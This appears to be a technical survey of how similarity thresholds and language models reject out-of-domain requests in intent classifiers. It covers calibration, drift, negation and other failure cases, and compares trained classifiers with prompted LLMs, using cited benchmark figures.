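| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

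E5-base had the best ranking but nearly the worst precision. Tacheny calibrated each encoder by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts the encoder's cosines to the human scale. The curve always rises, so it changes the cosines without changing their order. After calibration, one threshold gave similar precision with all six encoders.

The curve can't remove real disagreements between encoders. Depending on which two encoders were compared, they disagreed about which of two sentence pairs was more similar in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons. The scale also depends on the people who rated the pairs, and the converted values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets with different rating instructions. For an intent classifier, it would be better to fit the curve on labelled customer messages.

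When the embedding model changes, a new threshold can be set without labels by matching the share of inputs that the old one accepted. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, studied caches that reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. With MiniLM, their threshold was 0.55. With gte-base, random pairs of questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.76, so the same threshold accepted everything. They raised it to 0.85, which is as close to the middle of gte-base's nearest-match scores as 0.55 is to the middle of MiniLM's.

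Setting a new threshold to accept the same share as the old one also carries over the old threshold's faults. Kulkarni and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of the answers that MiniLM's threshold allowed the cache to reuse. On two of the three datasets, it judged only 2.1% to 3.9% suitable. They chose that threshold to put the cache under load, so these results are weak evidence about caches in general, but a new threshold that accepts the same share could be equally bad.

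The same encoder can also produce different scores when different code runs it. vLLM's *From Text to Multimodal Routing* (2026) describes a fault of this kind in the project's Semantic Router, which can route requests by comparing an attached image with written descriptions. The router ranked the wrong subject area highest for nine of 11 test images. The encoder gave a passport image a cosine of 0.7204 with the matching description in the reference software, but 0.1576 in the router. The router's code combined the encoder's outputs incorrectly, skipped a step that rescales pixel values, and resized images differently. The developers had first suspected that the encoder was too weak.

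Correcting the code left the router with outdated thresholds. In June, after the fixes, the project opened the GitHub issue *image-routing.yaml thresholds need recalibration after the encoder-correctness fixes* (2026). The sample image rules had a threshold of 0.10 because scores from the faulty code ranged from about 0.04 to 0.17. If corrected scores are generally closer to the passport's 0.72, that threshold might accept almost any image. In the issue, the project requests new measurements on a live system, a comparison of both kinds of error before and after the change, and a record of the exact encoder build used. The build record matters because the model's name alone would not have revealed the fault.

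The project's guide to writing these rules, *Embedding Anchor Design Principles*, warns that thresholds don't carry over between text and images either. The default text threshold of 0.70 would have blocked every image rule. The guide advises developers to keep a small labelled set of inputs and rerun it whenever they edit the examples.

### When the traffic changes

Customers' requests can change while the model, examples and threshold stay the same. Suppose the scores of known requests are normally distributed with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.768 rejects 5% of them. If customers start phrasing requests less like the stored examples and the mean falls to 0.82, the same threshold rejects 15%. A new product or a news event can also bring in out-of-domain questions of kinds that the validation set didn't include.

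A March issue, *bug: default domain classifier underperforms on unseen data* (2026), reports tests of the classifier that Semantic Router uses to sort prompts by subject. It correctly classified 74.5% of prompts worded like exam questions and 60.0% of prompts worded casually. The developers wrote most of the prompts themselves, and the two groups may have differed in difficulty as well as style. They also found that an earlier accuracy of about 82% came from questions in the training data. On 14,042 questions that the classifier had not seen, accuracy was 78.2%. None of these tests measured rejection, but a threshold on such a classifier's confidence would be subject to the same change in wording.

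In July, the project proposed adjusting thresholds as conditions change, in *feat: add adaptive thresholding and policy calibration* (2026), because it considered fixed similarity cut-offs brittle across subjects, customers and datasets. The proposed feature would calculate new thresholds from saved evaluation data and present them as explicit configuration changes, with a report on both kinds of error. The proposal rules out changing thresholds silently while the router handles requests, which is sensible because a threshold that resets itself without fresh labels can drift.

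### What monitoring would reveal

Different failures leave different traces, and some are visible without labelled data.

| Failure | What would reveal it | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-matches in validation | A suspiciously perfect validation AUROC, then a much higher rejection rate after launch | Only for AUROC |
| Worse ranking after an update | Lower AUROC on a fixed test set | Yes |
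| Too many acceptances for new intents | A sudden rise in traffic to those intents | No |
| A changed encoder or faulty code | Different embeddings for a few fixed inputs | No |
| Changed wording or subjects | A shift in the scores of live messages, then errors in a labelled sample | Only for the sample |

The rejection rate is the easiest of these to track. On CLINC150, the threshold from reused data rejected about 3% of validation inputs and roughly 65% of test inputs. The test set's larger share of out-of-domain inputs explains only part of that rise, so a developer would have noticed the problem within hours of launch. Smaller changes take more data to detect. If a system receives 1,000 messages a day and normally rejects 20%, chance alone will usually move the daily rate by up to 2.5 percentage points either way.

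A threshold can stop working even if the rejection rate stays stable. After an update that worsens the ranking, the system might reject 50 more supported requests a day and accept 50 more unsupported ones, so the number of rejections would stay the same. Rerunning a fixed labelled test set would reveal this if the set contains near out-of-domain inputs and none of its texts are among the stored examples.

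A developer can detect a changed encoder by saving the embeddings of a few dozen inputs and recomputing them after every release. The cosine similarity between each new embedding and its saved copy should be very close to 1. Comparing embeddings with those from the reference software also catches code that was wrong from the start, which saved copies from the same code would miss. After vLLM corrected its image code, all 20 images in a test had cosines above 0.999 with the reference software. Automated tests can run this check, but vLLM Semantic Router's image tests that need the model itself don't run automatically, according to another of the project's issues.

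Detecting a change in what customers ask requires a labelled sample of recent messages, including accepted ones. Fixed inputs and a fixed test set can't reveal such a change. With 200 accepted messages, a developer could notice a rise in the out-of-domain share from 5% to 15%, but not from 5% to 6%.

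## Which inputs does a similarity threshold misjudge?

A classifier misjudges some kinds of input even when the threshold is well chosen and the model hasn't changed, because their similarity scores don't reliably indicate whether the system can help. The table groups these errors by cause and gives an example of each for the banking assistant, whose three intents are checking a balance, transferring money and reporting a lost card.

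| Cause | Example | Usual error | Would a different threshold fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near out-of-domain request | "Can I raise the limit on my credit card?" | False acceptance | Partly, by rejecting more known requests |
| Reversed meaning | "Don't send $50 to Anna" | False acceptance | Rarely |
| Two requests at once | "What's my balance, and can you send Anna $50?" | The system misses one or both | No |
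| Misleading wording | "I'm transferring to another university, do you have student accounts?" | False acceptance or wrong intent | Rarely |
| Missing context | "Yes please" | Either error | No |
| Indirect or unusual phrasing | "My wallet's gone" | False rejection | Sometimes |
| Typing errors, dialect or another language | "ive lots my crad" | False rejection or wrong intent | Sometimes |

Lowering the threshold can correct a false rejection only if the right intent has the highest score. Otherwise, the user gets a wrong answer instead of a rejection. Raising the threshold prevents some false acceptances but usually causes more false rejections.

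Classifiers often assign the wrong intent to messages in live traffic. In tests of five systems on chatbot messages, Arora and colleagues found that accuracy on messages with known intents ranged from 48% to 84% at a threshold of 0.1. Because the threshold was so low, most of the errors were presumably wrong intents, which no threshold can correct.

### Unsupported requests close to a known intent

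In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Jianguo Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) built two datasets to compare near and far out-of-domain inputs. The first used the banking and credit-card queries from CLINC150, which cover 15 intents each. In each subject, they held out five intents that resembled some of the other ten. For example, they treated questions about when a bill was due as out-of-domain but kept questions about the amount of a bill as a known intent. For the second, they held out 27 of Banking77's 77 intents at random.

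The far inputs in both datasets are CLINC150's own out-of-domain queries. Jianguo Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of these and found four related to banking and none to credit cards.

They trained five models on five or ten examples per intent and put a threshold on softmax confidence, not cosine similarity. They chose the threshold with the highest sum of accuracy on known intents and out-of-domain recall, separately for near and far inputs. RoBERTa generally did best, and the table gives its results with ten examples per intent.

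| Dataset | Known accuracy, far test | Known accuracy, near test | Out-of-domain recall, far | Out-of-domain recall, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking | 89.2% | 76.6% | 95.6% | 86.4% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | 87.5% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 83.9% |
| Banking77 | 70.3% | 59.7% | 94.0% | 79.1% |

Both tests use the same known queries. Known accuracy is lower on the near test mainly because catching near inputs requires a stricter threshold. On Banking77, the precision figures imply that the system rejected about 34% of known queries on the near test and 17% on the far test. It still accepted one in five near inputs.

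Near inputs were harder to detect because their confidence scores overlapped with those of known inputs, while far inputs tended to score lower. Training RoBERTa on all the available examples instead of five per intent didn't solve the problem, because its confidence rose for near inputs as well as known ones.

Shared keywords don't seem to explain most of RoBERTa's confusion between similar intents. The word "bill" is common in both bill intents, and "credit" and "score" appear in requests to see a credit score and to improve one. Jianguo Zhang and colleagues took the pairs of intents that RoBERTa confused most, hid the five words that each pair shared most often, and ran the classifier again. It still misclassified most of these pairs. In one question about when to pay a water bill, only "i … to … what day i … to … my water …" remained, yet RoBERTa assigned it to the bill-amount intent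 with 84% confidence.

Shared keywords therefore can't fully explain the high confidence. But a sentence with that many gaps is unlike anything in the training data, so the confidence may also reflect softmax's general tendency to pick a known intent even when none fits well.

Later work has improved detection of near inputs without solving the problem. Embeddings from larger language models help, although the largest LLaMA model still accepted one in five unsupported banking requests. In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) used ChatGPT to write unsupported requests that resemble supported ones. Classifiers did worse on these than on general out-of-domain requests, but training on them improved detection of both kinds.

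Training on near examples therefore seems a better remedy than a stricter threshold. Developers can also store near examples as negative examples, as in Dialogflow CX. Real messages are a good source of them. For example, users asked the fitness-supplement chatbot in Arora and colleagues' study about the "role of electrolytes powder", which was on topic but outside the chatbot's intents.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

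Two sentences with opposite meanings can have a higher cosine similarity than two with the same meaning. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but often replace most of its words when they rephrase it. "Send the money to Anna today" and "Do not send the money to Anna today" share six of their eight distinct words, an overlap of 75%. The first sentence and "Please pay Anna her cash this afternoon" share only one of 12, or 8%.

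Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, studied this problem in software that uses a cosine threshold to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. The software included filters that remove duplicate documents, caches that reuse stored answers, and a deployed "drift guard" that checks whether a rewritten instruction still matches the original. It did not include any intent classifiers.

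The guard accepted any rewrite with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. It accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, but also all 56 edits Frias gave it that changed an instruction's meaning. One of those edits changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

A better threshold would hardly have helped, because the scores overlapped. Harmful edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993. Frias measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful rewrites accepted and the share of harmful edits caught. Approving everything gives 50%, and no threshold exceeded 58%, even when Frias tuned it on the test data. The guard did worst on edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity. In the first of two sets of edits, every instruction with a weakened "must" scored higher than every faithful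 rewrite.

Frias built a balanced set of 80 text pairs to separate the effects of meaning and wording. Each of 20 original texts appears in four pairs, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning and similar or different wording. Frias tested nine encoder configurations, based on seven models, at five thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95. The thresholds came from existing software and vendors' advice. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 70.0%, and the median was 52.5%.

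The better encoders contained useful information about meaning. The best two configurations separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 79% to 90% when both shared the same number of words with the original. But the best threshold depended on how much wording the two texts shared, and it typically differed by 0.26 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording.

Frias tried to correct for this with a rule that used both cosine similarity and word overlap. The rule's balanced accuracy was 75.0% on one set of edits but 53.3% on another set from a separate writing session. These figures are rough because the datasets have only ten pairs for each combination of task, meaning and wording, and one person labelled them. The results for the deployed guard cover a single system.

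*Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Yuwei Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in encoders for intent classification. The researchers used GPT-4 to write negated versions of requests from CLINC150, Banking77 and HWU64, then tested whether four encoders placed a request closer to another request with the same intent than to its own negation. For example, "I want to order a pizza" should be closer to "I need pizza" than to "I don't want to order pizza". The encoders succeeded only 19% to 24% of the time.

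If "I want to order a pizza" is the only stored example, a threshold that rejects "I don't want to order a pizza" will usually also reject "I need pizza". Storing more examples can raise the score of "I need pizza", but it can't lower the negation's score if each input is scored by its similarity to the nearest example.

Retraining on generated examples raised the best encoder's success rate from 23% to 51%. Storing negated examples under a separate label may also help. Another test measured whether the encoders placed each utterance closer to an intent's name or to a negated version of that name. They placed 78% to 87% of negated requests closer to the negated name, but did the same with 10% to 22% of ordinary requests. Asking for confirmation before a transfer seems safer than relying on either method.

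Yuwei Zhang and colleagues note that customers often use negation after a system has misunderstood them. One false acceptance can therefore lead to another if the classifier gives "No, I don't want to transfer money" a high score for the transfer intent.

### Two requests in one message

Suppose the examples of two intents lie at 0 and 90 degrees, and a message that combines them lies at 45 degrees. Its cosine similarity to each intent is 0.71, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects the message even though the assistant supports both requests. A threshold of 0.7 accepts it, but if the classifier returns only the highest-scoring intent, the assistant will answer one request and ignore the other.

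The scores may still be enough to detect the mixture. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) tested classifiers, none with a rejection threshold, that use a language model's internal activations to sort prompts into mathematics, code or general text. They combined mathematics and code samples in five known proportions, then compared each classifier's probability of "mathematics" with the true share.

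The most accurate classifier compares the average and spread of each activation with stored values for each class. With a small Qwen3 model, its typical error was 9 percentage points when the mathematics came first and 12 when the code came first. Two small neural networks trained on the activations had typical errors of 18 to 27 points. A program could use such estimates to detect a mixed message, then either ask the user which request to handle first or split the message and classify each part.

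Messages with more than one request may be uncommon in some services. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,030 utterances that a smartwatch voice assistant had rejected and found only six such messages. That count leaves out messages in which the assistant accepted one request and missed the other.

### Misleading wording

A request can also contain words that are typical of a different intent. To test this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite mathematics problems to look like programming tasks, with three levels of disguise. People could still recognise the problems as mathematics. The table shows how often different classifiers recognised them.

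| Classifier | Original problems | Light disguise | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on averaged Qwen3-32B activations | 86.9% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Cosine similarity, Qwen3-32B activations | 96.8% | 64.9% | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| Cosine similarity, Qwen3-8B activations | 94.2% | 78.6% | 54.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | not given | 98% | 98% | 64% |

Cosine similarity held up better than the trained network under light and medium disguise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network's boundary depended heavily on vocabulary, so programming terms could push a problem across it. Under heavy disguise, both methods did far worse than guessing among three classes, which means the problems' activations were closer to those of code than to those of mathematics. A threshold could reject these problems only if their activations also differed from those of ordinary code,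 which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

Ordinary customers cause similar errors by accident. In the mattress-shop data from Arora and colleagues, one customer asked about a "20 % discount available on emi", a monthly instalment plan. All four chatbot platforms matched the question to the intent about instalments instead of the one about offers. Another customer wrote "Trail option are there", meaning the shop's 100-night trial. Three platforms assigned this to cash on delivery, whose training examples include "Can I get COD option?", and the fourth assigned it to instalments. Raising the threshold could at best turn these wrong answers into rejections.

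Some people also word requests to get past a filter. A similarity threshold is weak protection against them, so a system that can do serious harm needs separate safeguards, such as limits on what it can do without approval.

### Replies that make sense only in context

A classifier that uses only the latest message gives "Yes please" the same score in every conversation. Any threshold will therefore misjudge the reply either when it confirms a transfer or when it accepts an offer unrelated to any intent.

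*Out-of-Domain Intent Detection Considering Multi-Turn Dialogue Contexts* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how much earlier turns in a dialogue help detect out-of-domain messages. It used STAR, a collection of dialogues with 150 intents, and treated messages labelled "out of scope", "custom" or "ambiguous" as out-of-domain. Each message had about six earlier turns on average. The table compares three methods with and without those turns.

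| Method | Known F1, latest message only | Known F1, whole conversation | Out-of-domain F1, latest message only | Out-of-domain F1, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, threshold 0.5 | 17.3% | 41.0% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| ADB, with a learned radius for each intent | 23.3% | 44.8% | 17.6% | 20.6% |
| Extra class trained on artificial outliers | 23.4% | 44.0% | 16.8% | 19.5% |

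Including the earlier turns raised F1 on known intents to roughly double or more, but rejection of out-of-domain inputs stayed poor. When Lang and colleagues halved the training data, ADB's out-of-domain F1 was higher without the earlier turns (21.3%) than with them (18.2%).

In one dialogue, a customer reported that somebody had taken $500 from an account. When the assistant asked for the account number, the customer replied, "What am I doing on this chat?" A classifier trained on artificial outliers assigned this reply to an intent about asking for a PIN, while Lang and colleagues' method, Caro, correctly rejected it as out-of-domain.

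Caro reached an out-of-domain F1 of 54.8%. Most of the improvement came from finding likely out-of-domain messages in unlabelled conversations and training on them. Without that step, it scored 21.5%. The unlabelled data contained every out-of-domain message from the training set but only 30% of the in-domain ones, so ordinary chat logs, where out-of-domain messages may be rarer, could be a poorer source. A classifier trained with all the correct labels reached 64.5%.

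Adding the whole conversation can also introduce irrelevant information. A version of Caro without its step for removing such information had an out-of-domain F1 on the smaller dataset of 37.1% with the full history and 40.7% with at most three turns. A developer can often avoid the problem for short replies such as "Yes please" by handling them in the part of the dialogue that asked the question, before comparing them with the full list of intents.

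### Valid requests that the system turns away

Schneider and colleagues examined the requests that a confidence threshold rejected in live use. Their smartwatch assistant supports older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries with tasks such as emergency calls, medication reminders and general questions. It used Google's Dialogflow to classify requests, and 6% to 7% fell below the threshold. The team collected these over six months, removed duplicates and mid-dialogue replies, and labelled the rest.

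| Rejected utterance | Share |
|---|---|
| Speech not meant for the assistant | 70.6% |
| Clear request for a supported function | 24.1% |
| Clear request for an unsupported function | 3.4% |
| Unclear request, or more than one | 1.9% |

Of the rejected utterances meant for the assistant, 82% were clear requests for something it could do. But if the same shares applied to all rejections, these false rejections would make up only about 1.6% of all requests. The true figure is probably lower, because background speech made up a larger share of rejections before the team removed duplicates.

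Lowering the threshold could have let in more background speech along with the valid requests. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a simple second classifier on embeddings of the rejected utterances. It recognised 90% of those that people had meant for the assistant, and 81% of the utterances it picked out were in fact meant for the assistant. The text therefore contained useful information that the confidence threshold did not capture.

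Many of the rejected valid requests were open-ended, such as general-knowledge questions and requests for news, which people can phrase in many ways. Others contained transcription errors. For example, the speech recogniser confused the German word "Tassen" (cups) with "Tasten" (buttons).

#### Unusual phrasing

Indirect requests are especially hard for embeddings. Yuwei Zhang and colleagues tested a centroid classifier with ten examples per intent and no threshold. With the best encoder, accuracy was 86% on ordinary requests and 34% on indirect ones, such as "I am really hungry" for ordering food. Some of the errors are debatable because an indirect request can fit several intents. With the four encoders, a direct request was closer to an indirect version than to its own negation only 2% to 4% of the time. A threshold low enough to accept the indirect request would therefore almost always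 accept the negation too.

Arora and colleagues tested how much their systems relied on familiar wording by removing training sentences that nearly matched another example in meaning. BERT's accuracy on known intents fell from 73.5% to 57.1% for the mattress shop's messages, but only from 83.6% to 82.3% for the supplement seller's. The benefit of adding varied examples can therefore differ greatly between chatbots.

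Tuning the threshold on the mattress-shop data still leaves many errors. *Exploring the Advantages of Dense-Vector to One-Hot Encoding of Intent Classes* (2022) set the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections were equally frequent. Both rates were 25.9% with softmax scores and 18.6% with the best alternative.

Newer systems have improved more at rejection than at understanding these messages. Zaera and colleagues passed uncertain inputs to a fine-tuned language model and rejected 74% to 84% of the out-of-domain messages in the three HINT3 datasets. Accuracy on messages with known intents was 75.9% for the mattress shop, 83.0% for the supplement seller and 55.7% for the gaming site. BERT had similar accuracy on known intents in 2020, but at a threshold of only 0.1.

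#### Typing errors

Typing errors reduce some models' accuracy much more than others'. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) added random typing errors to 500 voice-assistant requests from MASSIVE. Among models with reasonable accuracy on clean text, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 26 percentage points. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean text, at 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as Qwen2.5-7B, which lost the least. The test used one random set of errors, so the exact ranking could change with another set.

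*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) lists seven common kinds of noise in real messages, including abbreviations, synonyms and differences in punctuation and capitalisation. A developer who tests a threshold only on tidy sentences may not learn how it handles any of them.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found that typing errors can also make a threshold accept too many wrong answers. They studied models that take a message and a list of options and return a probability for each option. When a threshold was chosen on clean text to guarantee a certain accuracy among accepted answers, the guarantee failed on text with ordinary typing errors. In exploratory tests, training on text with errors improved accuracy on such text without reducing it on clean text.

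#### Dialects and other languages

Dialects also reduce accuracy, though how much depends on what changes. In *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025), intent accuracy was consistently lower on Bavarian dialects than on Standard German, where it was at least 89.8%. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) describes similar gaps in earlier studies.

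By contrast, *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties* (2024) found that accuracy fell by an average of only 0.10 to 2.48 points when it applied dialect-style grammar to standard text. Unfamiliar words and spellings may therefore reduce accuracy more than grammar does. These figures don't measure how often a threshold rejects dialect speakers' messages, so a service with many such users would need to measure that separately.

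A threshold chosen in one language may not suit another. Brom and Weigang used English data to choose a threshold for Jev, a commercial model, that would keep accuracy among accepted answers at 95%. The threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other language and regional settings. Choosing a separate threshold for each language, as Dialogflow CX allows, requires labelled messages in each.

Some systems reject other languages by design. Arora and colleagues labelled every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out-of-domain, even if it asked for something the chatbot supported in English. If a multilingual encoder correctly matched such a message to an intent, they would count the match as a false acceptance.

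## Can a large language model do the job instead?

A large language model can sort requests into intents and reject unsupported ones without any training examples. In the most thorough recent test, a large language model caught far more out-of-domain inputs than a trained classifier did, but it wrongly rejected more supported requests and took about 400 times as long. There is little published evidence on how well current models reject near out-of-domain inputs.

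### A prompt in place of a threshold

The direct method is to list the intents in a prompt, add the user's message and ask the model for one of the intents or "unknown". *Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that describes the task, lists the supported intents, specifies the answer format and ends with the message. A longer version adds a few example messages after each intent. Other systems use a language model only as an encoder and still apply a similarity threshold.

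For the banking assistant, the prompt would list "check balance", "transfer money" and "report a lost card", and the right answer to "Can I raise the limit on my credit card?" would be "unknown". The developer has no score to compare with a cut-off. The rejection rate depends on the prompt, the list of intents and the software that reads the answer.

### What sets the rejection rate

Small changes in wording can have large effects. Wang and colleagues tried five prompts with Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023.

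| Prompt | Known accuracy | Out-of-domain recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.8% | 49.5% |
| Gives the model a different role | 61.6% | 40.8% |
| Asks for a name for each unsupported intent | 63.3% | 28.4% |
| Puts the message before the task | 51.8% | 33.4% |
| Asks for reasons before the answer | 55.5% | 42.0% |

Like lowering a threshold, changing the role or asking for new names raised accuracy on known intents and reduced out-of-domain recall. The other two changes reduced both. A developer can't tell in advance which effect a prompt edit will have.

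Descriptions of the categories matter too, if they match the way people labelled the data. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, asked four language models to sort scanned documents into 16 types, such as invoices and letters. Definitions that included the dataset's conventions, for example that "budget" includes check stubs, raised accuracy by about 6 points for two models and 1 point for a third, but lowered it by 2 points for the fourth. Dictionary definitions didn't appreciably help any of them. For intents, a useful description would probably include the assistant's limits, for example that "transfer money" doesn't cover recurring payments.

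In a separate test of rejection, Larson and Leach added a "none of the above" option and told the models not to choose it merely because they were unsure which of two listed types was right. Without such an instruction, a model might reject a customer's request because it could fit either of two supported intents.

Rejecting out-of-domain inputs gets harder as the list of known intents grows. Wang and colleagues varied the number of known intents while keeping the number of unsupported ones at 20. They compared ChatGPT with UniNL, a trained detector that scores an input by its nearest known examples. The table shows out-of-domain recall.

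| Known intents | ChatGPT, names only | ChatGPT, five examples per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 48.5% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| 30 | 30.6% | 47.6% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 31.9% | 32.8% | 77.3% |

Part of the fall in recall is unavoidable, because an unsupported request is more likely to resemble a supported intent when the list of intents is longer. UniNL's recall fell by 14 points for that reason or similar ones, but ChatGPT's fell by 41 points without examples and 56 with them.

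*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) merged narrow intents about laptop shopping into broader ones. As intents became broader or more numerous, the language models got worse at detecting out-of-domain inputs, more so than a trained encoder did.

The same model and prompt can also have different rejection rates, depending on how the software interprets the answers. With all 150 CLINC150 intents in the prompt, ChatGPT answered 8.5% of test inputs with a label that wasn't on the list, such as "math" for a question about prime numbers. Wang and colleagues counted these answers as failures. Larson and Leach counted an unlisted label as a rejection, since the model had in effect found that nothing on the list fit, but they counted an unreadable answer as an acceptance.

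### Early results

The first models were much better at sorting known requests than at rejecting unsupported ones. With 25%, 50% and 75% of Banking77's intents known, ChatGPT rejected 39%, 22% and 16% of out-of-domain inputs, while UniNL rejected 93%, 78% and 86%. In the test with 20 known intents and no examples, GPT-4's accuracy on known intents was 87.5%, compared with ChatGPT's 74.8%, but its out-of-domain recall was only one point higher, at 49.5%. These were 2023 models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

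Arora and colleagues tested seven models on the HINT3 data and three sets of shopping questions from Amazon. Their prompts included a description of each intent and the stored examples most similar to the message. Mistral Large had the highest average out-of-domain recall, 64.1%, followed by Claude 3 Haiku with 60.1%.

A sentence encoder fine-tuned on the known intents scored 37.8%, or 48.9% when it was also trained on artificial out-of-domain messages. The researchers made these messages by deleting or scrambling keywords, so that "looking for a gaming laptop" might become "looking for a". The encoder took 0.03 seconds to answer, while Claude 3 Haiku took 1.7 seconds.

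Arora and colleagues also applied a similarity threshold to a language model. Mistral 7B first picks a known intent from a list that has no "unknown" option. The program then takes the model's internal vector for the message and averages its cosine similarity to the training examples of that intent. If the average is below the threshold, the program rejects the message.

On the supplement seller's messages, this raised out-of-domain recall from 37.6% to 78.2% but lowered known accuracy from 86.3% to 73.6%. On the gaming site's messages, recall rose from 20.5% to 95.0%, but known accuracy fell from 68.9% to 41.1%. A different threshold could have reduced the loss of accuracy, with a smaller gain in recall. The extra step took about 0.3 seconds and requires access to the model's internal vectors, which companies that sell models through an API may not provide.

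### Models of 2025 and 2026

The widest recent comparison, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (July 2026), covers 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters but doesn't test rejection. The prompts require exactly one of the listed labels and include no "unknown" option, so a model that follows the instructions assigns a listed intent even to out-of-domain queries.

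The paper reports that Mistral 7B, the most accurate model overall, took 49 milliseconds per message on an older graphics card, while a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters took 21. It also reports that one small reasoning model scored zero on a voice-assistant dataset because it used up its 20-token limit before giving an answer. If the software treated missing answers as rejections, the assistant would have rejected every message.

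A developer who runs an open model can read the probability the model assigns to its answer and set a threshold on it. How well this would work probably varies by model. On the voice-assistant data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 33 for Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned. The paper didn't test whether a threshold on these probabilities rejects the right inputs.

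Tests of larger models also fail to measure rejection. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) turned 49 datasets into multiple-choice questions and gave them to 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. No model scored above 60% on the main test, against an estimated 81% for people. The correct intent was always among the options, so the models never had to reject a query.

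Rodrigues and Vas tested rejection when they compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with RoBERTa on CLINC150. Claude was better at rejecting out-of-domain queries and RoBERTa at classifying in-domain ones, so their accuracy over the whole test set was similar, at 88.5% for Claude and 89.1% for RoBERTa. On ATIS, a set of flight enquiries with many labelled examples, RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Claude 84.1%. Some ATIS labels combine two intents, and Claude often returned plausible combinations that weren't on the list of labels.

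Claude's clearest advantage was with new intents. Rodrigues and Vas divided CLINC150 into two hypothetical apps with 75 intents each and trained RoBERTa on one. It scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the other because it could not produce the other app's labels. Claude was given each app's list of intents and scored 94.3% and 93.9%.

The 0% figure makes cheaper methods look worse than they are, because a system that compares messages with stored examples can be updated by adding examples, without retraining. With only five examples per intent, however, a nearest-example classifier using MiniLM scored just 64.2% on the full CLINC150 test.

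### Passing on only the doubtful messages

A two-stage system uses a fast classifier for clear cases and sends the rest to a language model. Arora and colleagues ran their encoder several times on each message with random parts of the network switched off, and passed the message to Claude 3 Haiku when the runs disagreed. With ten runs, average F1 was 69.6%, about halfway between the encoder's 65.8% and Claude's 73.6%. Average latency was 1.0 seconds, compared with 2.3 for Claude alone. The paper's main result, a loss of about 2 points for half the latency, excludes a dataset whose messages differed from the training data. Including it, the loss was about 4 points.

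Zaera and colleagues use DistilBERT as the lightweight classifier. They measure uncertainty with NNK-Means, a clustering method that learns a set of representative vectors from the training messages and approximates each new embedding as a mixture of them. If the mixture is a poor match, the message is unlike the training data, and the system passes it to the large language model.

Llama 3.1 8B then receives descriptions of DistilBERT's three most likely intents and chooses one of them or "out-of-scope". Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned it with five messages per intent. Each message appears once with the correct intent among the options and once without it, in which case the right answer is "out-of-scope". Training the model to reject messages this way requires no real out-of-domain data.

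The table gives F1 over all classes at different thresholds on the rebuilding error. A lower threshold passes more messages on.

| Threshold | HINT3 average, fine-tuned Llama | Their own live messages, fine-tuned | Their own live messages, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 72.2% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| 0.10 | 75.2% | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| 0.05 | 76.1% | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| None, all passed on | 75.7% | 85.0% | 74.8% |

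Without fine-tuning, Llama made the system worse the more messages it handled. When Llama handled every live message, fine-tuning raised its out-of-domain recall from 40.3% to 69.8% with almost no loss of precision. But sending the fine-tuned model every message was no better than sending it only the doubtful ones.

Zaera and colleagues report accuracy and routing shares but not the time or money saved. For a rough estimate, suppose RoBERTa processes every message and passes 20% of them on to Claude Haiku 4.5. RoBERTa takes 2.4 milliseconds and Claude typically takes 981, so the average is about 2.4 + 0.2 × 981 = 199 milliseconds. Claude costs $0.25 per 1,000 requests, so the price falls to $0.05 per 1,000 messages. The customers whose messages go to Claude still wait about a second.

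The savings shrink when many messages are out-of-domain. Such messages made up 54% of the supplement seller's messages in HINT3, and the system passed on 96% of them at its most cautious setting. The language model would therefore receive 52% of the seller's traffic from out-of-domain messages alone.

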